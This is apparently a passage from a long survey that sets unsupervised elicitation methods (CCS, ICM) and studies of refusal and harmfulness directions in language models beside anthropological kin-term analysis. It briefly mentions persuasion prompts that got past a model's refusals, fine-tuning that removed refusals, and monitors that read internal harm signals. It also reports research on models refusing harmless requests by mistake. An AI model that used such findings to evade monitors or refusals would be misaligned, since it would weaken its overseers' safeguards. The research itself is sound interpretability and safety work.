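One response is to specify more of the form. Kaarel Hänni described a general version of this idea on behalf of a team in the winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. In this version, a researcher lists some concepts and the relations among them, then searches the model for features that stand in those relations. The proposal draws on Ramsification, which defines a theory's new terms by their role in the theory. If a theory includes the claims that electrons have charge and cause lightning, then "electron" and "charge" refer to whatever makes those claims true, or as nearly true as possible.

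On this view, CCS uses a theory of truth with two clauses, and Hänni's team proposed adding more. A truth feature should respect every rule of inference, so if it marks "A" and "if A then B" as true, it should also mark "B" as true. A probability feature should obey the laws of probability. The team sketched similar searches for a model's preferences, for the quantities a physics model treats as conserved, and for planning, where the value of a situation should equal the value of its best available option. They had not yet run these experiments.

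Adding relations does narrow the candidates. For the statements A, B and "A and B", the requirement about negation allows all eight combinations of true and false, but the rule for "and" allows only four. Labels based on a random word like "Banana" would satisfy that rule by luck for half of such triples, but essentially never for all of a thousand triples. The rule also settles which group is "true". If A is true and B is false, then "A and B" is false. Reversing all three labels would break the rule by making "A and B" true while A is false.

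But logical consistency still leaves many candidates other than truth. With 20 independent basic statements, and any number of compounds built from them, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) logically consistent ways to assign truth values. Each describes a possible world, and logic alone does not determine which one is actual. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to defeat more elaborate versions of CCS. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and a consistent set of beliefs has the same logical structure whether or not it is true. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt Burns's suggestion that the truth-like features would be few enough to list and check one by one, because language models can represent a great many features. A strict search for consistency might exclude some real people's beliefs, which are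 often inconsistent, but it would not exclude false beliefs that are consistent.

Hänni raised the same difficulty for preferences. The standard axioms for choosing between gambles hold for anyone who ranks them by the expected value of some quantity, whatever that quantity is. A feature that satisfied the axioms might record how much the model favours each gamble, or only how much money each one pays on average. It is also hard to distinguish "suppose A, then B" from "A implies B" in ordinary sentences, and a model may not interpret them as the logician intends.

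Hänni also argued that relations are preferable to labels because a feature that two or three relations can single out must be natural to the model, whereas a probe trained on thousands of labels may have learned its category from the labels. This is a good argument that the search finds a feature natural to the model, but the banana experiment shows that it may not be the feature the researcher wanted.

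Laurito, Maiya, Hänni and colleagues tried to repair the normalisation step instead. Their paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), proposes sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, which should remove distractors such as "Banana". *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) keeps the original loss and builds on it.

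A few labelled facts, such as the truth of "2 + 2 = 4", would connect the form to the world, and Hänni mentions this option in a note. But if a model answers the labelled questions truthfully, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe may learn either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers fitted probes on cases where a model answered truthfully, then applied them to cases where it answered falsely. Probes on the middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the false output. The word "true" may therefore correspond to more than one thing inside a model.

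### Internal coherence maximisation

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) offered a different answer to the objection that many features are consistent. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. ICM uses the model's output probabilities and does not need its activations. It is applied to pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants.

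For a set *D* of examples *x* with labels *y*, the method scores

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures the mutual predictability of the labels, which is high when the model assigns a high probability to each example's label after seeing all the other labeled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the search could score well by giving every example the same label.

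There are too many possible labellings to check them all, so ICM searches step by step. It begins with about eight examples labelled at random. It then draws an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the other labelled examples, repairs any contradictions this creates, and keeps the change if U has gone up. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it escape a bad start, but it does so less often as the search proceeds. Finally, Wen and colleagues fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on the labels it has produced.

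In an example from the paper's first version, the set already marks "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" as true, and the search draws "5 + 5 = 10". The two answers to 5 + 5 cannot both be true, so ICM compares keeping 8 with switching to 10. It switches, because once 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 5 = 10 are both marked true, the model can easily predict that 5 + 5 = 8 is false. Keeping 8 would mark one correct sum true and another false, which would leave the model no coherent pattern to predict from.

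Wen and colleagues tested the method on three standard tasks and on guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The figures are the percentages of test examples that Llama 3.1 models answered correctly.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
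| Is response A more helpful and harmless than B? (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The supplied labels were the correct answers except on Alpaca, where they came from one human annotator per example. People were about 60 per cent accurate on the blog posts, so ICM drew out an ability that the model could not have learned from human labels. The results were so close to those from training on the real labels that the researchers suspected a mistake and re-ran the method on files with the labels removed.

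Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train assistants at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In the first version of the paper, they trained two assistants from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one using ICM labels and the other using human labels. The ICM assistant won 60 per cent of comparisons between the two. In the revised version, they used Claude 4 Sonnet, and the two assistants performed equally well on average. The ICM assistant was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and code.

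Wen and colleagues designed one experiment so that ICM would fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". They asked the model which poem was better and counted the sun poem as the right answer. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task pointed to the sun and the model's notion of a good poem has no special connection with it. ICM can recover only a concept that is already salient to the model. As a study of the model's own categories, however, the experiment stopped too early, because the paper reports only the score for the sun and not what distinguished the poems that the model called better.

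### Tests of unsupervised elicitation in 2026

Much of this success may be possible without searching for coherent labels. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with methods that need much less computation, using the same tasks. One method showed the model a few examples with randomly chosen labels. This closed between 53 and 93 per cent of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, but they show the model what kind of answer to give. The concept itself has to come from the wording of the question and what the model learned in training.

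Another simple method took the model's first guesses, corrected the contradictions among them, and fine-tuned the model on the result. It nearly matched training on supplied labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaked some of the right answers into a method that was supposed to work without any. The rule tied together responses that shared the same correct label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and several of the listed responses are wrong. The rule required these wrong responses to be all true or all false, so one obviously wrong response was enough to show that the others were wrong too.

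Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent, then collapsed to about 46 per cent before the search finished. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels, which the method is meant to do without. When they raised the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, the low-compute unsupervised methods improved less than training on correct labels did, probably because the larger training runs taught the models something new.

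These tasks were favourable in ways that real uses might not be. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder ones. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to test CCS, PCA, probes trained on easy labelled examples, and a method related to ICM that needs less compute and feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples.

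The researchers first added distractions to the maths problems. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation, and less than two with a change of tense. The researchers hypothesise that distractions more prominent to the model cause larger losses.

They then used statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt was about political leaning, and almost every method's labels still did when the prompt was about accuracy. The one exception, which combined the votes of many PCA directions, did not repeat this success on a set of online comments. On those comments, most methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness,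 or better, even when the prompt was only about sexual explicitness.

The methods also had trouble when one category was rare or absent in training. Canavan and colleagues tested whether they could rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on sequences that were all or nearly all safe, as they would be in practice. The score was the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. Only the probe trained on easy labelled examples exceeded 0.75, scoring 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one. Its examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger, so it had gained some content from very simple labels.

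The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct label. A good method would give confident labels to the maths and uncertain ones to the politics. None of the unsupervised or easy-example methods did this reliably. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that the relative of ICM marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Combining CCS with easy labelled examples, or pooling many probes, helped in some tests but not others. The researchers worry most that such failures would go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no answers to check against.

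The tests did not include ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, and larger models may behave differently. But the results with political leaning are strong evidence against the idea that asking for a concept by name is enough to get it.

### A human concept or the model's own

All of these studies withhold human labels during training, then judge success by agreement with those labels in testing. They aim to recover a concept that people already have, such as truth or helpfulness, from a model that may apply it better than people can. A probe that follows political leaning instead therefore counts as a failure.

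The same result is useful to a researcher who wants the model's own categories. It shows that the model separated those statements more strongly by political leaning than by accuracy, without being instructed to. But the finding is limited by what the investigators supplied, because they chose statements that varied in both respects and could recognise political leaning because they had labels for it. If the most prominent difference had been one they had not labelled, they would have seen only a low score.

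A contrast pair offers only two classes, and CCS has no option to leave a statement unclassified, as a speaker might leave a colour chip unnamed, because its loss penalises probabilities near one half. The confident labels for political opinions may therefore show little about whether the model treats such opinions as facts.

In principle, ICM leaves more room for the model's own scheme because any coherent way of dividing the examples can score well, but the prompt usually names the concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) recommends ICM for ethics because it reduces dependence on scarce and possibly biased human labels, but a prompt for a moral judgement still supplies a category. In the discussion under the online post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, one reader who tried to replicate the method thought that the concept names in the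 prompts and the consistency rules accounted for much of its results.

The same reader also ran it on a collection of everyday moral dilemmas to see which division it would find. It separated restraint, self-care and keeping to principles from assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end. This comes closer to an emic result than anything else in this line of work, because few people would have thought of that division beforehand. But this was one informal run, and the description of the two groups came from asking the system to explain its labels, so the description could be wrong even if the grouping is real.

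Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with correct labels to which they had added random errors until both sets were equally accurate. The model did better with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that these labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are systematic and mark places where the model's category differs from the human one. Collecting those mistakes and sorting them by kind would be more informative about the model's categories than the accuracy score.

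Even a language model's own categories owe a great deal to people. *Position* (2026), a paper about image models, points out that "unsupervised" methods often depend on human choices built into earlier training, and asks researchers to state which parts of a method are really free of labels. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so truth and helpfulness are, unsurprisingly, often salient in these models. Success with those concepts is little evidence that the same methods would recover a category that no human writer had used.

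## Refusal and harm in language models: contrasts drawn from behaviour

Frake inferred a distinction solely from how Yakan onlookers reacted to different ways of entering a house. Refusal is one of the most visible ways language models react to their inputs. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but the models also turn down harmless requests that sound dangerous, questions that lack necessary details, and tasks beyond their abilities. The English word "refusal" covers all of these. A model may have one category behind its refusals, such as "harmful", or several that share one human label.

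Unlike contrast-consistent search, which needs a researcher to build contrast pairs, *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's behaviour. The method groups inputs by how the model responds to them, then looks for the few internal properties that would have to change for the model to respond differently.

### Causal differentiating concepts

Suppose a language model reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for doctors and lawyers and no for painters and teachers. For people in middle-income occupations, such as accountants, it answers yes more often if they are men. The biographies fall into four groups by behaviour: high earners, men in the middle, women in the middle, and low earners. Two concepts, occupation and gender, explain all four groups.

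A concept is a causal differentiating concept for two groups if it meets two conditions. First, giving a member of one group the other group's value of that concept sometimes changes the model's behaviour to match the other group's. Second, changing any other single concept never does this. Gender meets both conditions for men and women in middling occupations. The sparsity assumption is that every concept behind the behaviour differentiates at least one pair of groups in this way. Other pairs may differ in several concepts at once.

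The method trains a small network to compress the model's final-layer activation into a short list of numbers, *ẑ*, with one number for each concept the researchers hope to find. A simple linear classifier must be able to predict the behaviour group from *ẑ*. Training also compares inputs from different groups, which is why the method counts as contrastive learning. For groups *k* and *l*, it guesses a change δ that has only one non-zero entry, and it penalises

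min over i, j of ‖ẑⱼ − ẑᵢ − δ‖²

where *i* runs over sampled inputs from group *k* and *j* over sampled inputs from group *l*. The penalty is small if at least one input from each group can be found that differ in a single number. Across all pairs of groups, the guessed changes must make use of every number in the list.

Prediction alone would leave the concepts mixed together. Goyal and colleagues prove that if behaviour depends on the true concepts *z* in a suitably simple way, a list that predicts it perfectly has the form *Az + b*, where *A* can be any invertible matrix that mixes the concepts. Every such list predicts equally well because the classifier can undo the mixing.

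The single-change requirement removes this freedom. If gender is coded as 0 for women and 1 for men, and occupation as 0, 1 or 2, then a woman and a man who both have occupation 1 are (0, 1) and (1, 1), which differ in one number. A network could record the same information as gender plus occupation and gender minus occupation, but the two people would then be (1, −1) and (2, 0), which differ in both numbers and so violate the requirement. Under the two assumptions, the only remaining solutions are the true concepts, in some order and on some scale.

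The researchers first tested the method on 20,000 artificial data points, made by scrambling two or three known factors with various mathematical functions. They measured disentanglement, which is 1 when each learned number reflects only one factor. The method scored between 0.89 and 1.00, while versions without the single-change requirement never scored above 0.54.

Next, they simulated salary judgements for 20,000 real biographies using the rule above. The table gives disentanglement scores for three language models.

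| Language model | Trained to reconstruct activations | Also trained to predict behaviour | With the single-change requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

These differences are large, but the conditions were favourable. The language models only supplied activations, and the researchers made up the salary judgements so that the sparsity assumption would hold. They also chose the size of the compressing network by its disentanglement score on a validation set, which requires knowing each person's gender and occupation level, so labels helped to select the final design even though they were not used in training. The test shows that the method can pick two relevant factors out of everything a biography mentions, provided that the sparsity assumption is true.

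### Two axes of refusal

Nobody knows the true concepts behind refusal, so the researchers' last experiment was a case study. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones, and 500 "pseudo-harmful" ones, which sound dangerous but are safe. They used stock phrases such as "I cannot" to estimate the probability that the model would refuse each prompt. They then grouped the prompts into high, medium and low probability and trained the method to find two concepts.

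The training did not use the labels of the three prompt sets, yet the sets separated clearly in the plotted results, and the differences between them ran along the axes. Goyal and colleagues interpret one axis as harmfulness and the other as topic. Under this interpretation, pseudo-harmful prompts are as harmless as ordinary prompts but share a topic with harmful ones. The results for Qwen-7B were similar.

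The evidence for this explanation of why models refuse safe requests is thin. The researchers had fixed the number of concepts at two, and the training had to use both, so they could not have found that refusal depends on a single scale. They chose names for the axes after looking at the plot. The three sets also came from different collections, which probably differ in style and length as well as topic, and the second axis might reflect any of these differences. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity assumption is hard to verify for a real model.

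### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a similar split but started instead from prompts that people had already labelled harmful or harmless. Models usually refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest, so it is hard to tell whether an activation reflects the harm or the coming refusal. The researchers therefore examined harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

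They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the earlier position, the exceptions lay closer to other instructions with the same harm label, whether or not the model refused them, but at the later position they lay closer to instructions that got the same response.

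The difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean the directions coincide and 0 that they are at right angles. But adding either direction to the activations for a harmless instruction made the models refuse it, so refusals alone could not show that the directions had different roles.

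To separate the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to the instruction. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is better evidence than the cosine because it shows that the two directions affect the model's answers differently.

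Later work supports the split between harmfulness and refusal, though not for every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B. It initially reversed 23 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-8B, but this fell to zero in a stricter test that compared the direction with random ones of the same size.

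Refusal may depend on something that "harmfulness" describes only loosely. Reblitz-Richardson built a set of "moral" directions from texts about right and wrong, then, in 42 matched pairs of requests, replaced part of one request's activation with the corresponding part of the other's. In OLMo-3-7B, replacing 16 moral directions produced 66 per cent of the full effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. The harm direction alone produced 33 per cent of the effect on refusal, so the other moral content seems to have added nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the moral directions produced 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on moral judgements.

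The OLMo comparison is uncertain because the sample was small and the confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal included zero. But if the difference between the models is real, two models that refuse the same request may do so for different reasons.

### How many directions refusal has

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction governs refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searching for directions that met a definition of refusal instead of averaging labelled prompts. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction influenced refusal. They also showed that two directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers, so a low cosine similarity does not establish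 that two mechanisms are separate.

The five dimensions do not necessarily correspond to five categories, because the researchers searched for any direction that controlled the same behaviour and trained all the directions towards the same target responses. Testing whether different reasons for refusing have different directions would require comparing refusals made for different reasons.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals for safety, such as those involving hate speech or help with crime, as well as refusals of incomplete requests, requests for abilities the model lacks, questions that treat it as a human, and harmless requests that it refuses by mistake. For each kind, they subtracted the average activation on benign prompts from the average on prompts the model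 ought to refuse, using at least 32 of each. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The safety directions formed one cluster, and those for missing abilities or missing information formed another.

A cosine of 0.5 between two of these directions can arise without any overlap between the kinds of refused prompt behind them, because most of the directions start from the same average of benign prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refused prompt are as far from each other as each is from the benign average, the three averages form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between the two directions is exactly 0.5.

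Steering gives better evidence that the kinds of refusal have something in common. Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93 per cent of the benign ones, but the manner of refusal varied. The direction for questions that treat the model as human made Gemma stress that it was not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds share a core and that more specialised features shape the wording. Their other interventions suggest that refusals unrelated to safety also depend on components outside the safety direction.

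Two further studies support dividing refusals by reason. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports separate directions for refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals due to unsafe requests, and links each to its own stated rationale. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examines maths and coding questions that have no valid answer. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the direction that marks such questions was nearly perpendicular to the safety-refusal directions, which may be why the models often answer them anyway.

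Mistaken refusals may not form one category. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks, such as translation or sentiment analysis, on texts with alarming content. Its refusals of harmful requests shared a consistent direction, but the direction for mistaken refusals varied by task and had an average cosine of 0.41 with the harmful one. In the model's representations, refused translations clustered with answered translations rather than with refused sentiment tasks. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests a reason. Harmful training examples also contain innocent wording, and the harmless requests that models refuse lie closer to this wording than the ones they accept.

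The word "refusal" covers several things. A judgement of harm is at least partly separable from the tendency to refuse, and refusals for lack of ability or information differ internally from refusals for safety. The number of categories is less clear, because it depends on which prompts researchers compare and how different two directions must be to count as separate.

### Prompts, behaviours and names

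The choice of prompts limited what these studies could find. All of them used prompts selected for their relation to refusal, and many of the prompts came from benchmarks whose makers had already labelled them harmful or harmless. Goyal and colleagues kept those labels out of training, but their prompts still differed mainly in ways connected with harm. If Llama also refused more readily when a user seemed young, these prompts would not have revealed it, just as Munsell chips, which vary only in colour, cannot reveal a distinction between wet and dry.

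Differences in wording are another difficulty. Maskey and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals, and it was almost perfectly accurate from the model's first layer, before much processing could have taken place. They point out that the two sets of prompts came from different sources and used different words, so the probe may have detected only those differences.

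Goyal and colleagues can group behaviours by clustering a model's output probabilities, without an expert's list, but they still have to choose which outputs to measure, and this limits the behaviours they can find. Because they measured stock refusal phrases, a deliberately vague reply could be counted as an answer, and "I cannot help with that" would count the same whether the model refused because the request was dangerous or because it didn't know the answer. Grouping replies by the reason given might yield different concepts. A researcher could also let the model sort its own refusals first, which would bring the groups closer to an emic description.

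The names for these directions come last, as they did with colour words. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an online summary, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question about harm is not refusing to answer it. One of the researchers agreed that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description. The direction may encode producing words such as "No" and "Sorry", and it is unclear whether the model also represents the idea of declining. The name "harm direction" needs the same caution, because in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token that happened to end the instruction explained the readings along such a direction in 71 of 75 training runs.

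Researchers can test a name by changing the thing it refers to while holding everything else constant. The question about harm did this for refusal, since it made "Certainly" the appropriate answer to a harmful request. A similar test of Goyal's "topic" axis would use harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic, matched for length and style. If the prompts still separated along that axis, "topic" would be the wrong name.

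### Separate signals for a monitor

A monitor that tracks only the refusal direction will miss cases where a model is about to answer a harmful request, even though a separate harmfulness signal may still be high. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a classifier called Latent Guard. On harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was 75 per cent accurate, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The signal also changed little when further training made the model accept harmful requests.

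The opposite mismatch, a strong refusal signal with a weak harm signal, can identify harmless requests that the model is about to refuse by mistake. A signal that a question has no valid answer could be used to warn users when the model answers it confidently anyway.

A monitor based on harmfulness directions needs examples from many kinds of harm, because Zhao and colleagues found that these directions vary between risk categories more than refusal directions do. A monitor trained on requests about weapons might miss requests about fraud. Monitors also need testing on each model, because Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo and Llama differed so much.

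Developers may prefer to make the two signals agree. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a model is more likely to refuse a request it represents as harmful. If the coupling works, the signals should disagree less often, and a monitor that relies on disagreement would have less evidence when the model represents the harm incorrectly.

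## American kin terms: the triad test

In 1960 Anthony Wallace and John Atkins analysed fifteen English words for blood relatives, from "grandfather" to "niece". In 1964 A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade analysed the same words differently. Both pairs of anthropologists used componential analysis, as Conklin had for the Hanunóo pronouns, and both analyses fitted the vocabulary. Early cognitive anthropologists often tested their methods on American kinship because, as Boster explains, English-speaking readers could check the results against their own intuitions. Intuition did not settle the choice between these two analyses, so Romney and D'Andrade devised a test.

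### Two analyses of the same words

Wallace and Atkins described each relative by sex, generation and line of descent. They counted generations up or down from ego, the person whose relatives they were describing. They divided line of descent into three categories. Lineal relatives are ego's ancestors and descendants. Colineal relatives include uncles, whose ancestors are all ego's ancestors too, and nephews, whose ancestors include all of ego's. Cousins are ablineal, because ego and a cousin each have some ancestors that the other lacks.

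Romney and D'Andrade began by writing each relative as a path from ego, with + for a step up to a parent, − for a step down to a child and 0 for a step across to a sibling. A grandfather is ++, an uncle is +0 and a cousin is +0−. The path from a grandfather back to ego is −−, which is also the path from ego to a grandson, so "grandfather" and "grandson" are reciprocal terms. Romney and D'Andrade gave reciprocal terms the same distance in generations and recorded the direction separately. They also used only two lines, direct and collateral.

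The table compares the two analyses for seven of the male terms and "cousin". It leaves out sex, which both analyses treat the same way.

| Term | Wallace and Atkins | Romney and D'Andrade |
|---|---|---|
| grandfather | generation +2, lineal | two generations away, up, direct |
| father | generation +1, lineal | one generation away, up, direct |
| brother | generation 0, colineal | same generation, direct |
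| son | generation −1, lineal | one generation away, down, direct |
| grandson | generation −2, lineal | two generations away, down, direct |
| uncle | generation +1 or +2, colineal | one generation away, up, collateral |
| nephew | generation −1 or −2, colineal | one generation away, down, collateral |
| cousin | any generation, ablineal | same generation, collateral |

On Wallace and Atkins's scale, a grandfather is one step from a father and four steps from a grandson. In Romney and D'Andrade's analysis, he differs from each in only one respect.

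The analyses also disagree about brothers. Wallace and Atkins put them in the same line as uncles, while Romney and D'Andrade put them with fathers and sons. According to Horsten's *Kinship Terminology As A Deictic System*, Ward Goodenough objected in 1965 to separating brothers and sisters from the rest of the nuclear family. English usage gives him some support. "Step-" and "-in-law" go with "father", "mother", "son", "daughter", "brother" and "sister", while "great-" goes with "uncle" and "nephew", and only a cousin can be "second" or "once removed". But Goodenough, who served as his own informant, found that he could think about some of the terms in more than one way, and he accepted each way as valid.

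### Burling's argument

Robbins Burling thought the problem went beyond these two analyses. In a 1964 paper subtitled "God's Truth or Hocus-Pocus?", he pointed out that nobody had considered how many analyses of a set of terms are logically possible.

Conklin's table of the eight Hanunóo pronouns can be filled in 40,320 ways, or 840 if we ignore the order of the three distinctions and which value of each counts as "yes". An analyst can also split the words in two, then split each group by its own question, and continue until every word stands alone. Eight words allow 135,135 such trees. Burling added that analysts may use distinctions with three or more values, leave some combinations empty, or include more distinctions than they need, which makes the possibilities practically endless.

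Burling's second point was that an analysis can predict which word people will use without describing how they choose it. He called the attempt to discover the speakers' own reasoning an "illusory goal". He saw a componential analysis as a set of rules that happens to work (the "hocus-pocus" of his subtitle), useful for predicting how people use terms and for checking that the data are complete.

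Dell Hymes replied that the number of analyses matters only if all of them are equally likely. The analyst should find out what questions the speakers themselves ask when they sort things, and this rules out most of the possibilities. Burling accepted the clarification, but it does not answer his second point, because more than one analysis may remain, and both analyses of the kin terms used distinctions that English speakers readily understand.

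Wallace still argued that an analysis must capture what the terms mean to the people who use them, and that researchers should look for evidence of this outside the analysis itself. He and Atkins had already distinguished structural reality, which an analysis has if it predicts usage, from psychological reality, which it has if it also reflects how people think. They had claimed only structural reality for their own analysis. Burling objected to tests of psychological reality, which Wallace and Frake both favoured, arguing that nobody can infer thought from behaviour.

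Much later, Wierzbicka's *Kinship semantics* (1987) proposed limiting the choice in advance by writing every definition with lexical universals, meanings that every language has a word for. This would also keep the analyst's own language out of the definitions.

Two analyses that fit the vocabulary equally well may predict different results on another task. The actual results can then count against one analysis and could give a reason to prefer the other, though they could not show that it was the only possible analysis.

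### Fifty-six triads

For their triad test, Romney and D'Andrade gave 116 high-school students every possible set of three from the eight terms in the table above, and asked which term was most different from the other two. The number of triads for *n* items is

n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6

which gives 8 × 7 × 6 / 6 = 56. Each choice also says something about the two items left over. A student who picks "father" from "grandfather, father, grandson" has treated "grandfather" and "grandson" as the closest pair, so that pair gets one point.

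The next table shows how two imaginary students would answer the four triads that "grandfather", "father", "son" and "grandson" can form. The first student considers how many generations away a relative is, and the second considers where the relative comes in Wallace and Atkins's order of generations.

| Triad | First student's odd one out | Second student's odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| grandfather, father, grandson | father | grandson |
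| grandfather, son, grandson | son | grandfather |
| grandfather, father, son | grandfather | son |
| father, son, grandson | grandson | father |

The first student gives two points each to grandfather–grandson and father–son. The second gives two points each to grandfather–father and son–grandson. The method is appealing because neither student has to explain, or even notice, the principle behind these choices.

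Eight terms make 28 pairs, and each pair appears in six triads, once with each of the other six terms. Adding up the points from 116 students gives each pair a score between 0 and 696. If everyone guessed, the scores would all be close to 232. Researchers put the scores in a similarity matrix, a square table with the terms along both sides.

Multidimensional scaling turns this matrix into a map. A computer places the terms as points in a space and adjusts them until similar terms lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The non-metric version, developed in the 1960s, uses only the order of the similarities, so it tries to put the most similar pair closest together, the next most similar pair next closest, and so on. Weller (2024), in *A. Kimball Romney*, notes that scaling can recover real maps. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions, balancing a better fit against a simpler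 map, and then interprets them. Rotating the whole map leaves every distance unchanged, so the output doesn't determine which way the axes should run or what they mean.

The students judged reciprocal terms, such as "grandfather" and "grandson", to be more similar than terms from neighbouring generations, such as "grandfather" and "father". Romney and D'Andrade also found that three dimensions of the scaling matched the three in their analysis: reciprocity, distance in generations, and line. They concluded that their analysis was closer to how people think.

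The evidence against Wallace and Atkins's scale is stronger than the evidence for every detail of Romney and D'Andrade's analysis. Romney and D'Andrade had assumed that terms seem more similar the more components they share. In their table, "grandfather" shares two components with "father" (direction and line) and two with "grandson" (distance and line), so the two pairs should seem equally similar. The students preferred "grandson", which shows that distance mattered more to them than direction, but the table does not weight the components. The results for the other pairs support the analysis more broadly. Horsten reports that all the pairs students matched most often differ by one component in Romney and D'Andrade's analysis, while some differ by more than one in Wallace and Atkins's. The pattern was less clear for pairs that students matched less often.

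Another of Romney and D'Andrade's tasks fitted the analysis less well. They asked high-school students to list all the kin terms they could, expecting order and frequency to show which terms were most prominent. P. J. Pelto pointed out in 1966 that reciprocal terms should then have been about equally prominent, but they were not. The students' age may be part of the reason, since people that young often have grandfathers but not grandsons. Pelto also criticised the use of male terms only, and suspected that Americans of different ages or sexes might have different kinship systems.

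Later studies mostly favoured Romney and D'Andrade. Samuel Fillenbaum and Amnon Rapoport found a good fit in 1971 using multidimensional scaling. In 1972, Sara Nerlove and Michael Burton confirmed the same dimensions with other techniques and concluded that adding female terms would not change the result. In the later comparisons that Weller describes, Romney and D'Andrade's model again fitted people's judgements better, and individuals varied around one shared model instead of dividing into groups. On that evidence, Pelto's suspicion that people used several systems was probably wrong, at least for the terms in these studies.

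### "My grandfather, my father, my grandson"

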